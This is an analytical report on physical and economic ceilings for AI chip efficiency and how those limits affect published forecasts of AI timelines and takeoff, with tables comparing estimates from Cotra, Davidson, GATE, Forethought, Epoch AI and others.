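Cost is the larger obstacle to running AI chips in orbit. An H100 on the ground uses about 1.6 kilowatts, including overheads, and that electricity costs around $7,000 over five years. If a satellite weighed 10 kilograms per kilowatt, the chip's share would be 16 kilograms, and the launch price would have to be below about $430 per kilogram to cost less than the electricity. A Falcon 9 launch costs a few thousand dollars per kilogram. This comparison leaves out the price of the satellite and the difficulty of replacing failed chips. Orbit makes more sense for a company that cannot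 get power on the ground at any price.

The first steps towards orbital data centres have been small. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single H100. That month Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan to link satellites carrying its TPUs, with two prototypes to be launched by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX applied to US regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. At 100 kilowatts each, a million satellites would supply 100 GW, close to the average power that the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030. At 10 kilograms per kilowatt, they would weigh a million tonnes, hundreds of times the mass launched worldwide in 2025.

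## Hardware ceilings in forecasts of AI timelines and takeoff

A ceiling on chip efficiency matters to a forecast only if chips get close to it before the forecast event happens. How soon they do depends on the headroom and on how fast chips improve:

years to the ceiling = log(headroom) ÷ log(1 + annual growth rate)

With 207-fold headroom and growth of 40% a year, hardware would reach the ceiling 16 years after the H100's release in 2022, or in 2038. The headroom estimate by Ho and colleagues has a standard deviation of a factor of five, so one standard deviation either way gives a range of 11 to 21 years.

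AI might also speed up chip research. The last column of the table assumes that from the start of 2027 each year brings as much progress as four years do now, so chips improve 3.8-fold a year. The last row counts from 2025.

| Headroom | Years at 40% a year | Date reached | Date if research runs four times as fast from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 times (one standard deviation below the central estimate) | 11 | 2033 | 2028 |
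| 207 times (central estimate for CMOS) | 16 | 2038 | 2029 |
| 1,000 times (one standard deviation above) | 21 | 2043 | 2031 |
| 6.5 OOMs (Landauer limit) | 44 | 2069 | 2037 |

In the central case, chips would become about 40 times as efficient in under three years and then stop improving. With faster research, chips reach the same limit sooner.

### The cap on prices in Cotra's forecast

Cotra's 2020 report estimates when a developer could first afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that makes the economy grow about ten times as fast. The largest affordable training run is the developer's budget multiplied by FLOP per dollar. Cotra compares this with the computation that transformative AI might need, which falls as algorithms improve. She accounts for hardware limits only by capping FLOP per dollar at 10²⁴.

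The cap has little effect on the report's median date of about 2052. If the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, FLOP per dollar rises about 1,800-fold between 2025 and 2052. That is 3.3 of the 6.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) that Cotra allowed, so only a cap below about 3.3 OOMs would delay the median. With a cap of 144-fold, the part of the improvement that Cotra explained in detail, the price would stop falling in about 2043.

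The effect on the probability of getting transformative AI this century is larger:

| Total improvement in FLOP per dollar | Probability of transformative AI by 2100 |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| 864-fold | 52% |
| Cotra's full forecast | 78% |

Each additional order of magnitude (OOM) adds roughly six or seven percentage points. The effect is fairly even because Cotra's uncertainty about how much computation transformative AI needs spans about 20 OOMs.

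According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the forecast, the blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the model added little to the assumption that Moore's law continues. The table only partly supports this. Even without hardware progress, the model gives a one-in-three chance, because budgets grow and algorithms improve. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* argues that the final distribution is too narrow because Cotra used single numbers for inputs such as the price trend, ignoring the uncertainty in them.

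Cotra's largest error was underestimating algorithmic progress. According to the 2026 review, Cotra was close on FLOP per dollar but expected algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Forecasters combine hardware and algorithms in a measure called effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by software efficiency. In Open Philanthropy's example, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software.

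The growth rates in the review imply that the effective compute available for training has grown 10.7-fold a year, with physical computation growing 3.6-fold and algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year. Cheaper computation accounts for a factor of only about 1.4, so effective compute would still have grown 7.6-fold a year if chips had stopped getting cheaper. A forecast for the next few years therefore depends much less on hardware ceilings than one for 2050 does.

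### Research effort and takeoff in Davidson's model

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) extends Cotra's approach to takeoff. Davidson measures takeoff as the number of years between AI capable of taking over 20% of cognitive tasks without much extra work and AI capable of taking over all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks is artificial general intelligence (AGI). The simplest version of the calculation is

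time to cross the gap = gap in effective compute ÷ (growth of spending + growth of FLOP per dollar + growth of software efficiency)

In Davidson's example, AGI needs a million times as much effective compute as some weaker AI. Spending grows at 30% a year, while FLOP per dollar and software efficiency each grow at 40%. These are continuous rates, so they add up to 110%, and effective compute grows a millionfold in about 13 years.

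If FLOP per dollar couldn't improve at all, the same gap would take 20 years to cross. With a ceiling ten times above the starting point, it would take about 16 years. Without a ceiling, FLOP per dollar rises about 150-fold during the 13 years of the crossing, so a ceiling higher than that would make no difference. Manufacturing costs imply a rough limit of 500 times the H100's performance per dollar, which wouldn't slow the crossing if it starts soon.

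The full model replaces the fixed growth rates with economic equations for research. In these equations, progress depends on the effort that goes into research, and further gains get harder to find as technology improves. *GATE* uses the standard form:

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ

H is hardware efficiency in FLOP per year per dollar, R is annual spending on research, and θ sets the overall pace. A positive φ slows progress as H rises, and a λ below 1 means doubling spending less than doubles the pace. Davidson also caps H, using the calculation from FLOP/J and electricity prices that *GATE* later adopted for its own ceiling of 10²³ FLOP per year per dollar.

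As AI automates more tasks, it adds to hardware and software research, and faster economic growth pays for more chips. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a median AGI date of 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years.

Whether the ceiling matters during such a takeoff depends on when takeoff begins and how much AI speeds up chip research. At Davidson's 40% growth rate, FLOP per dollar would rise only about fourfold in 3.6 years. If chip research ran four times as fast, it would rise more than 300-fold, using up most or all of the room below the manufacturing-cost limit. If takeoff began as late as 2041, ordinary progress would already have reached that limit.

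More recent inputs produce much earlier forecasts. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, John Crox updated Davidson's model in 2025 with Epoch AI's growth rates, and it forecast AGI in 2030. If chips' energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, it would be about 15 times the H100's by then, far below the central estimate of the CMOS ceiling.

The ceiling could matter more after AGI, because it affects how many copies can run. Davidson treats the ability to run ten billion AGIs as a sign that AI's collective abilities significantly exceed humanity's. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, a common estimate for the human brain, they would need 10²⁵ FLOP/s. With the H100's 16-bit efficiency and today's overheads, this would take about 16 terawatts, five times the world's electricity supply. At the CMOS ceiling, it would take about 80 gigawatts if the surrounding equipment improved equally.

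Davidson sees the price of running a single AGI as a smaller obstacle. An A100 rented for about $1 an hour and delivered about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s he assumes for a human brain cost about $10 an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that energy costs might have to fall by five orders of magnitude before AI can compete with human workers, presumably because they expect human-level AI to need far more computation. If Davidson is right about the brain, AI doesn't need much more hardware progress to become cheaper than people.

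### Gradual saturation in GATE

Chips are unlikely to improve at full speed until the day they reach a limit. *GATE* therefore multiplies the growth rate from the research equation by the share of the headroom that remains, measured in OOMs:

remaining share = (log H_max − log H) ÷ (log H_max − log H₀)

H₀ is the starting efficiency and H_max is the ceiling. The share starts at 1, falls to ½ when chips have gained half of the possible orders of magnitude, and approaches 0 as they near the ceiling, which they never reach.

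Applying this rule to energy efficiency greatly changes the estimated number of years to the ceiling. If efficiency can improve 207-fold and initially grows by 40% a year, chips would be only 29 times as efficient after 16 years. A 100-fold gain would take 32 years.

The table shows how much the choice of ceiling affects FLOP per dollar. With *GATE*'s default inputs, the research equation gives initial growth of about 32% a year. The table keeps that underlying rate constant to show the effect of the ceiling alone. The ceilings of 10²¹ and 10²⁵ are the ends of *GATE*'s range.

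| Ceiling (FLOP per year per dollar) | Gain after 10 years | Gain after 30 years | Gain after 10 years with research four times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 10 times | 120 times | 250 times |
| 10²³ | 12 times | 360 times | 1,200 times |
| 10²⁵ | 13 times | 640 times | 2,900 times |
| None | 16 times | 3,800 times | 60,000 times |

Raising the ceiling by a factor of 10,000 increases the ten-year gain by a factor of only 1.3 and the 30-year gain by a factor of five. If research runs four times as fast, the ten-year gain increases by a factor of nearly 12. The ceiling therefore matters much more to a forecaster who expects AI to speed up chip research greatly.

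*GATE* also uses the CMOS limit to cap the world's total computation. It assumes that computers can use at most the equivalent of 1% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth before their heat becomes a problem. At 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J, this allows 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year. That is about 200 million times what the world's AI chips could perform in a year at the end of 2025, so the heat cap hardly affects the results for the coming decades.

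### Forethought's three feedback loops

Forethought describes three feedback loops that could arise if AI took over the work of improving AI. AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or, together with robots, build more chips. Each loop might make progress accelerate until progress approaches a physical limit.

The estimate for software starts from a human lifetime of learning, which Forethought puts at 10²⁴ FLOP. Before OpenAI released GPT-6, Forethought assumed that training it would take 10²⁹ FLOP. If each operation is equally useful in both cases, GPT-6 would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, which leaves room for better software to improve efficiency by five orders of magnitude.

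Forethought thinks that software could also learn more efficiently than the brain. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and much of the material they learn from is poor. Evolution had to make brains out of living tissue and couldn't plan ahead. Forethought estimates that these factors add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 15 and a midpoint of 12.

Forethought adds the limits of the three loops to estimate how far effective compute could grow. The last column shows the same sum with chip technology limited to the roughly 2 orders of magnitude possible with CMOS.

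| What AI improves | Forethought's total | Total with CMOS chips |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 OOMs | 12 OOMs |
| Software and chip technology | 18 OOMs | 14 OOMs |
| Software, chip technology and chip production on Earth | 23 OOMs | 19 OOMs |
| The same, with all of the Sun's energy | 32 OOMs | 28 OOMs |

The hardware ceiling directly limits the chip-technology loop, which works by improving chips. It does not limit the software loop, because better software can run on existing chips. Building more chips doesn't change FLOP/J, but the ceiling still limits how much computation they can do with the available power. If solar panels cover only a tenth of the Earth's land, the 19 OOMs fall to about 18.

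The choice of hardware ceiling matters less than it appears to in the table because the software estimate is so uncertain. That estimate ranges from 9 to 15 OOMs, a spread of six, while the CMOS and Landauer ceilings differ by about four. Forethought has limited confidence in its methods and conclusions.

The loops also work at different speeds. *GATE* points out that software improvements apply to every chip already in use, while hardware improvements apply only to new chips. If an owner replaces 30% of a fleet each year with chips ten times as good, at the same total cost, the fleet's capacity rises 3.7-fold after one year. Software ten times as efficient would raise its effective capacity tenfold almost immediately.

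### When spending stops growing

Hardware ceilings could slow AI most once budgets stop rising rapidly. The computation used for frontier training has grown fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. If developers stopped increasing their budgets and the length of their training runs, computation would grow only as fast as FLOP per dollar. If that grew 49% a year, a tenfold increase in computation would take almost six years. Once FLOP per dollar reached its ceiling, computation would grow only with the budget, and a tenfold increase would take 78 years if the budget grew 3% a year.

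Falling prices could temporarily reduce the slowdown. Weak demand might force Nvidia to cut its prices, which it could do by a factor of about 2.7 before making a loss. A cut that large would provide a one-time gain equal to about two and a half years of ordinary progress in FLOP per dollar.

Flat spending on chips might also stop research budgets from growing, which could slow improvement even before chips got close to a physical limit. Under *GATE*'s default values, this effect would be moderate. With constant research spending, growth in FLOP per dollar would fall from 32% a year to 21% after a 100-fold improvement, not counting any slowdown from the ceiling. The default values come from rough estimates of how research responds to money, so the real slowdown could be larger.

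Epoch AI argued in mid-2025 that spending would slow because large projects take so long. Investors are unlikely to commit trillions of dollars before they know what AI will earn. They are more likely to expand in stages and check the returns from each before paying for the next. The larger the project, the longer they have to wait:

| What the developer needs | Investment in computing | Lead time |
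|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI's stock of computing was worth around $15 billion at the time and was growing 2.2-fold a year, a rate that would bring it to a trillion dollars in about 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI expected the stock to reach a trillion dollars in about 2035, which implies growth of about 1.5-fold a year.

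*GATE* also has this weakness. The model makes rapid expansion more expensive, but it doesn't explicitly include the steps that have to happen one after another. It finds that investing $25 trillion in AI immediately would be optimal, a result Epoch AI describes as dubious.

Governments or companies could shorten the delays by paying for several steps at once or applying for permits before they have the funding. Epoch AI accepted that the effect might be only half as large as it estimated, but still expected a slowdown. Nvidia's sales showed no sign of one by late 2026. Its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year, although the total computing power of the AI chips sold was growing more slowly than in 2023.

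### Software progress without new chips

AI could still improve quickly after hardware progress slowed if software research didn't need more chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models this case by holding the computation available for experiments constant while AI takes over the research. Better software makes the AIs doing the research more capable, and they then improve the software further.

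The result depends partly on how much AI speeds up research at first and partly on the returns to further effort. In the notation of *GATE*'s research equation, let S be the efficiency of software. If research effort grows in proportion to S, software's growth rate is proportional to

S^λ × S^(−φ) = S^(λ−φ)

Progress accelerates if λ is greater than φ, because each improvement helps research more than it hinders it by making the next improvement harder to find. If λ is smaller than φ, progress slows down even if AI does all the research. Neither outcome requires better hardware.

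The main objection is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. Epoch AI points out that slower growth in computation would mean fewer or smaller experiments, which would make better algorithms harder to discover. Some improvements might also work only at larger scales, so researchers would need more chips to find them. A hardware ceiling would then slow software progress too, though only indirectly.

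### AI-assisted chip design

AI already helps to design chips, but the published gains are small compared with what a fourfold acceleration would require. In *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024), Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaChip system arranged parts of the TPU v6e using about 6% less wire than human designers did. If wires use half of a chip's energy and all of them became 6% shorter, the chip would use 3% less energy. Chips that improve by 40% a year gain about 3% in a month.

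Other researchers have questioned how well the method works. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) found that simulated annealing, an older optimisation technique, generally did as well or better on the designs they tested.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to propose and test changes to code. The system removed unnecessary bits from a circuit for matrix multiplication, and Google planned to use the change in a future TPU. It also made an important part of Gemini's training software 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%. The software change needed no new hardware, but the circuit could save energy only after Google manufactured the new chip.

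More capable AI could contribute much more. It is well suited to circuit design because software can check whether a circuit gives the right answers and estimate its size, speed and power use. Better circuits could reduce the number of switches per operation. But most of the CMOS headroom depends on using less energy per switch, which requires not only better designs but also new materials, transistors and manufacturing processes that engineers have to test in physical experiments.

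Under *GATE*'s assumptions, the pace of progress rises with research labour to the power of 0.4, so a fourfold acceleration would take 32 times as much labour. The power for spending is only 0.14, so quadrupling the pace through spending alone would take about 20,000 times the budget. AI that could do the work of chip researchers might supply the extra labour far more cheaply than hiring people would. However, the power of 0.4 comes from work on the chess program Stockfish, and research that depends on laboratories and factories may speed up less with added labour.

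Any new chip also has to be manufactured. A better design can use an existing manufacturing process, but a new process needs new equipment. Epoch AI estimates that this equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive and that a major factory upgrade takes about two years in total. A new factory takes four to five years, longer than the median takeoff of 3.6 years in Davidson's model. Most chips available during a takeoff of that length would therefore come from factories that already existed or were under construction when it began, unless AI and robots made factories much faster to build.

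## Why the published estimates disagree

The published estimates range from almost no further improvement to 6.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Much of this range exists because people measured different things or started from different chips. The table compares eight estimates. Veedrac's estimate is from the 2021 article *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*.

| Estimate | Quantity | Baseline | Precision | Technology allowed | Horizon | Type of claim | Published headroom |
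|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dettmers | Performance per dollar | GPUs since 2018 | Down to 4 bits | GPUs and racks | 2026–27 | Projection | Almost none |
| Veedrac | Transistor density | Nvidia's Ampere GPUs, 2020 | Not relevant | Digital logic, flat or stacked | 2028 if flat, none if stacked | Projection if flat, physical possibility if stacked | 20 times if flat, far more if stacked |
| Ho and colleagues | FLOP/J | H100, 2022 | 16 bits | CMOS only | None | Bound | 207 times (2.3 OOMs) |
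| *GATE* | FLOP per year per dollar | H100, 2022 | 16 bits at the start, 4 at the ceiling | CMOS only | None | Bound | 5 OOMs (range 3–7) |
| Cotra | FLOP per dollar | V100, 2017 | 16 bits, later 8 | Any | 2100 | Projection | About 6 OOMs |
| Forethought | FLOP/J | Unnamed chip, 2025 | 8 bits at the ceiling | Any computer that erases bits | None | Bound | 6.5 OOMs |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Computation per dollar | H100, 2022 | 16 bits | Whatever industry can mass-produce | 15 years | Projection | 10 to 100 times |
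| Chen and colleagues | "Intelligence per joule" of whole systems | Not stated | Any | Any hardware and software | 10 years | Target | 1,000 times (3 OOMs) |

Epoch AI summarises Veedrac's argument as a 20- to 100-fold gain, but the numbers in the article are much higher. Flat chips would become about 20 times as dense. Stacking 100 layers would fit another 100 times as many transistors over the same area. Each transistor would still take up about two billion atoms, and Veedrac estimates that a more compact design could use 20 million. Together, the three steps give a gain of about 200,000-fold (5.3 orders of magnitude), though the last two are rough calculations of what physics permits.

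### Converting the estimates to a common measure

FLOP/J at 8 bits is a convenient measure because Forethought's ceiling already uses it. Nvidia's B200 is a reasonable choice for the present-day chip. It dates from 2024, but Nvidia had recorded no sales of the next generation, Rubin, by July 2026. The B200 achieves about 4.7 × 10¹² FLOP/J at 8 bits. A chip two years newer might achieve 1.7 to 2 times as much, which would bring every fixed ceiling 0.2 to 0.3 OOMs closer.

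Under the square rule, Ho and colleagues' 4-bit ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J falls by a factor of 4 to about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J at 8 bits, which is 250 times the B200's efficiency. Forethought's figure of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J needs no adjustment and is 6.4 million times the B200's efficiency.

*GATE*'s ceiling is a price, so the conversion has to reverse its assumptions about service life and electricity. Over ten years, 10²³ FLOP per year per dollar comes to 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar. At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁸ joules:

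10²⁴ FLOP/$ ÷ 3.6 × 10⁸ J/$ ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J

Without *GATE*'s rounding, the result is 5 × 10¹⁵ at 4 bits, which is the figure from Ho and colleagues that *GATE* started with.

Cotra's forecast doesn't specify an electricity price, so the same division gives only a minimum efficiency. A dollar that pays for 10²⁴ FLOP has to cover at least their electricity, which requires 2.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, or ten times as much at 10 cents. Cotra expected a move to 8-bit numbers, and even the lower figure is more than twice the central CMOS ceiling at that precision. Reaching Cotra's price would therefore take an unusually good outcome for CMOS, numbers shorter than 8 bits or a different technology.

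Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also forecast prices, but they discussed energy separately. The savings they thought possible from simpler circuits and slower clocks would make chips 7 to 200 times as energy-efficient as the H100. The B200 is already 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, which leaves a further improvement of 4 to 120 times.

Chen and colleagues attribute a factor of 20 to "silicon utilization and advances" but don't divide it between the two. If a waiting chip draws 40% of its full power, raising utilisation from 20% to 60% would cut the energy used for the same work about twofold, and raising it from 5% to 60% would cut it about sevenfold. Chips would then have to improve 3- to 10-fold to supply the rest of the factor of 20. The remaining factors, 10 for algorithms and 5 for the rest of the system, do not change a chip's FLOP/J. Elsewhere the roadmap sets a ten-year goal of improving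 end-to-end energy efficiency more than 100-fold, which is what the silicon and system gains would provide without the algorithms.

| Estimate | FLOP/J at 8 bits | Multiple of the B200 | OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, chips only | 1.4–4.7 × 10¹³ | 3–10 | 0.5–1.0 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 2 × 10¹³ to 5.8 × 10¹⁴ | 4–120 | 0.6–2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 250 | 2.4 |
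| *GATE* | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 270 | 2.4 |
| Cotra, minimum needed | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ to 2.8 × 10¹⁶ | 600–6,000 | 2.8–3.8 |
| Forethought | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 6.4 million | 6.8 |

The other two can't be converted. Dettmers focuses on performance per dollar and gives no figure for the remaining improvement. Veedrac's figures are for density, and the number of transistors on a chip doesn't determine how much energy each one uses. In the comments on *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, Veedrac acknowledged that the article did not address operations per joule.

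Several apparent conflicts disappear once the estimates are converted to a common measure. *GATE* and Ho and colleagues have the same ceiling. The chip improvement that Chen and colleagues need is well below that ceiling, as is most of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range. Conversion also removes part of the disagreement between Dettmers and Dan Fu, because the low utilisation that Fu describes in the essay summarised by Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* does not affect rated FLOP/J.

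### How much each cause contributes

The next table gives the approximate size of each cause. The sizes cannot be added to get a total, because several causes overlap and no estimate includes them all.

| Cause | Comparison | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 4-bit ceiling instead of a 16-bit one | 1.2 |
| Baseline | B200 instead of H100 (low), Cotra's own correction of the 2020 starting point (high) | 0.2–1.0 |
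| Memory | Training with memory ten times as efficient (low), text for one user with no better memory (high) | 0.5–2.3 |
| Technology | Landauer limit instead of CMOS | 4.4 |
| Price or energy | *GATE*'s assumptions about hardware cost, electricity and service life | 1.7 |
| Possible or expected | CMOS ceiling instead of ten more years at 30% to 40% a year | 0.9–1.3 |
| Software and systems | Chen and colleagues' factors of 10 and 5 | 1.7 |

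Precision and price explain the whole gap between the published figures of *GATE* and Ho and colleagues. Adding 1.2 and 1.7 OOMs to 2.3 gives 5.2, which *GATE* rounds to 5. Conversion slightly widens the gap between Forethought and Ho and colleagues, however, from 4.2 to 4.4 OOMs. Almost all of that gap comes from differences in the technology each allows.

Whether a forecast came true can depend on the numerical precision used to measure efficiency. In the comments on Veedrac's article, Jacob Cannell gave a 65% chance that ordinary AI chips would become ten times as energy-efficient by 2028, and a 10% chance that they would become 100 times as efficient. Cannell expected the tenfold gain to combine a factor of 2 from manufacturing with a factor of 5 from better low-precision matrix circuits. Veedrac was more pessimistic, and in *The pace of progress 4 years later* quotes an estimate by the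 AI model Claude that efficiency had risen about 2.9-fold at constant precision, on course for roughly 8-fold by 2028. But if lower precision counts, the tenfold gain arrived in 2024, because the B200 performs 12 times as many 4-bit operations per joule as the A100 performs 16-bit operations.

The distance to the Landauer limit also depends on whether one counts single transistor switches or whole operations. One commenter on the 2021 article thought chips were only three OOMs away. An H100 uses about 48 attojoules per transistor switch, which is 4.2 OOMs above the limit for erasing one bit. Forethought's figure is higher because it compares whole operations. A real chip makes thousands of switches per operation, while Forethought's ideal computer erases only ten bits.

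### Estimates that share inputs

Three of the sources give the CMOS result of about 200-fold, but only the CMOS paper derived it. Forethought cites it for its estimate of about two orders of magnitude within current technology. *GATE* uses it for both the price ceiling and the amount of computation that the Earth could support without overheating. *GATE* also came from Epoch AI, where all three of the CMOS paper's authors worked.

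An error in the original would therefore affect all three. If the true CMOS ceiling were ten times lower, *GATE*'s price ceiling and heat limit would each fall tenfold, and Forethought's estimate of two OOMs would fall to one. The method *GATE* uses to convert FLOP/J into a price isn't independent either, because it comes from Tom Davidson, whom Ho and colleagues thank for discussions about their paper.

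Forethought's figure of 6.5 orders of magnitude does not depend on the CMOS model. DaemonicSigil's calculation gives nearly the same ceiling, but it starts from the same thermodynamic principle and a similar count of erased bits, so the agreement helps check the arithmetic but is little evidence of whether anyone could build such a computer.

Veedrac and Ho and colleagues both use editions of the IEEE roadmap, but Veedrac relies on it much more. Veedrac's 20-fold gain comes directly from the roadmap's forecast for 2028. According to *The pace of progress 4 years later*, the roadmap's forecast date for a half-pitch of 8 nanometres has since moved from 2028 to 2033. (The half-pitch is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring repeated features, such as parallel wires.) The delay undermines Veedrac's date but barely affects Ho and colleagues' CMOS ceiling, because they took only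 the pessimistic ends of some ranges from the roadmap.

### Disagreements that remain

Dettmers disagrees with nearly everyone else about the next few years. He expects the last substantial gains, from better racks, to run out in 2026 or 2027, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of no improvement in computation per dollar at only 2%. Epoch AI's estimate of 49% annual growth since 2023 fits the other forecasts better so far. But that growth mostly reflects the switch to Blackwell chips, so Rubin and its successors will be a better test.

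Estimates of the CMOS ceiling differ partly because researchers disagree about how low a chip's voltage can go. Ho and colleagues allow 0.1 volts, but if practical chips need at least 0.5, the ceiling falls by about 0.5 orders of magnitude. Nvidia's efficient test chip went down to only 0.46 volts, so it is not evidence that large, fast chips could work at 0.2. The minimum energy per switch matters more, since Frank's leakage limit would lower the ceiling by 1.2 orders of magnitude.

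The disagreement about stacking is over whether more transistors help when power is limited. In the comments on *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, Cannell argued that GPUs had already reached their power limits. On this view, doubling the number of transistors without reducing the energy each one uses would leave more of the chip switched off. Veedrac replied that GPUs run well beyond their most efficient speed, so a chip with more transistors could run them all more slowly and do more work with the same power.

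Meta's measurements support Veedrac on the principle but suggest a small gain. Limiting a GPU to 1,000 watts instead of 1,200 gave about 14% more work per joule, or 0.06 OOMs. Nvidia's test chip was about 0.4 OOMs more efficient at a lower voltage, but ran much more slowly. Veedrac accepted that such savings would run out quickly if density kept growing exponentially. Stacking could still help more by shortening the path to memory, a benefit that density figures do not include.

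Recent progress in chip density has been disappointing. Veedrac's review found that the densest chips were only about 35% denser than Apple's M1 of 2020. At the historical rate of doubling every 2.5 years, density would have tripled in four years. On-chip memory cells were due to become just under 20% denser in the next manufacturing generation. Veedrac still considered the large gains from stacking logic "too speculative to judge".

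The widest disagreement comes from reversible logic. Ho and colleagues exclude it, but reaching Forethought's ceiling would require something close to it inside each arithmetic unit. A commenter on Veedrac's article dismissed it as a very distant prospect. Veedrac was less dismissive of technology beyond CMOS, expecting a few jumps with modest gains and noting that even a tenfold gain would extend progress by about a decade. Measured gains are still tiny. Vaire's factor of 1.41 is 0.15 OOMs, while the CMOS and Landauer ceilings are 4.4 OOMs apart.
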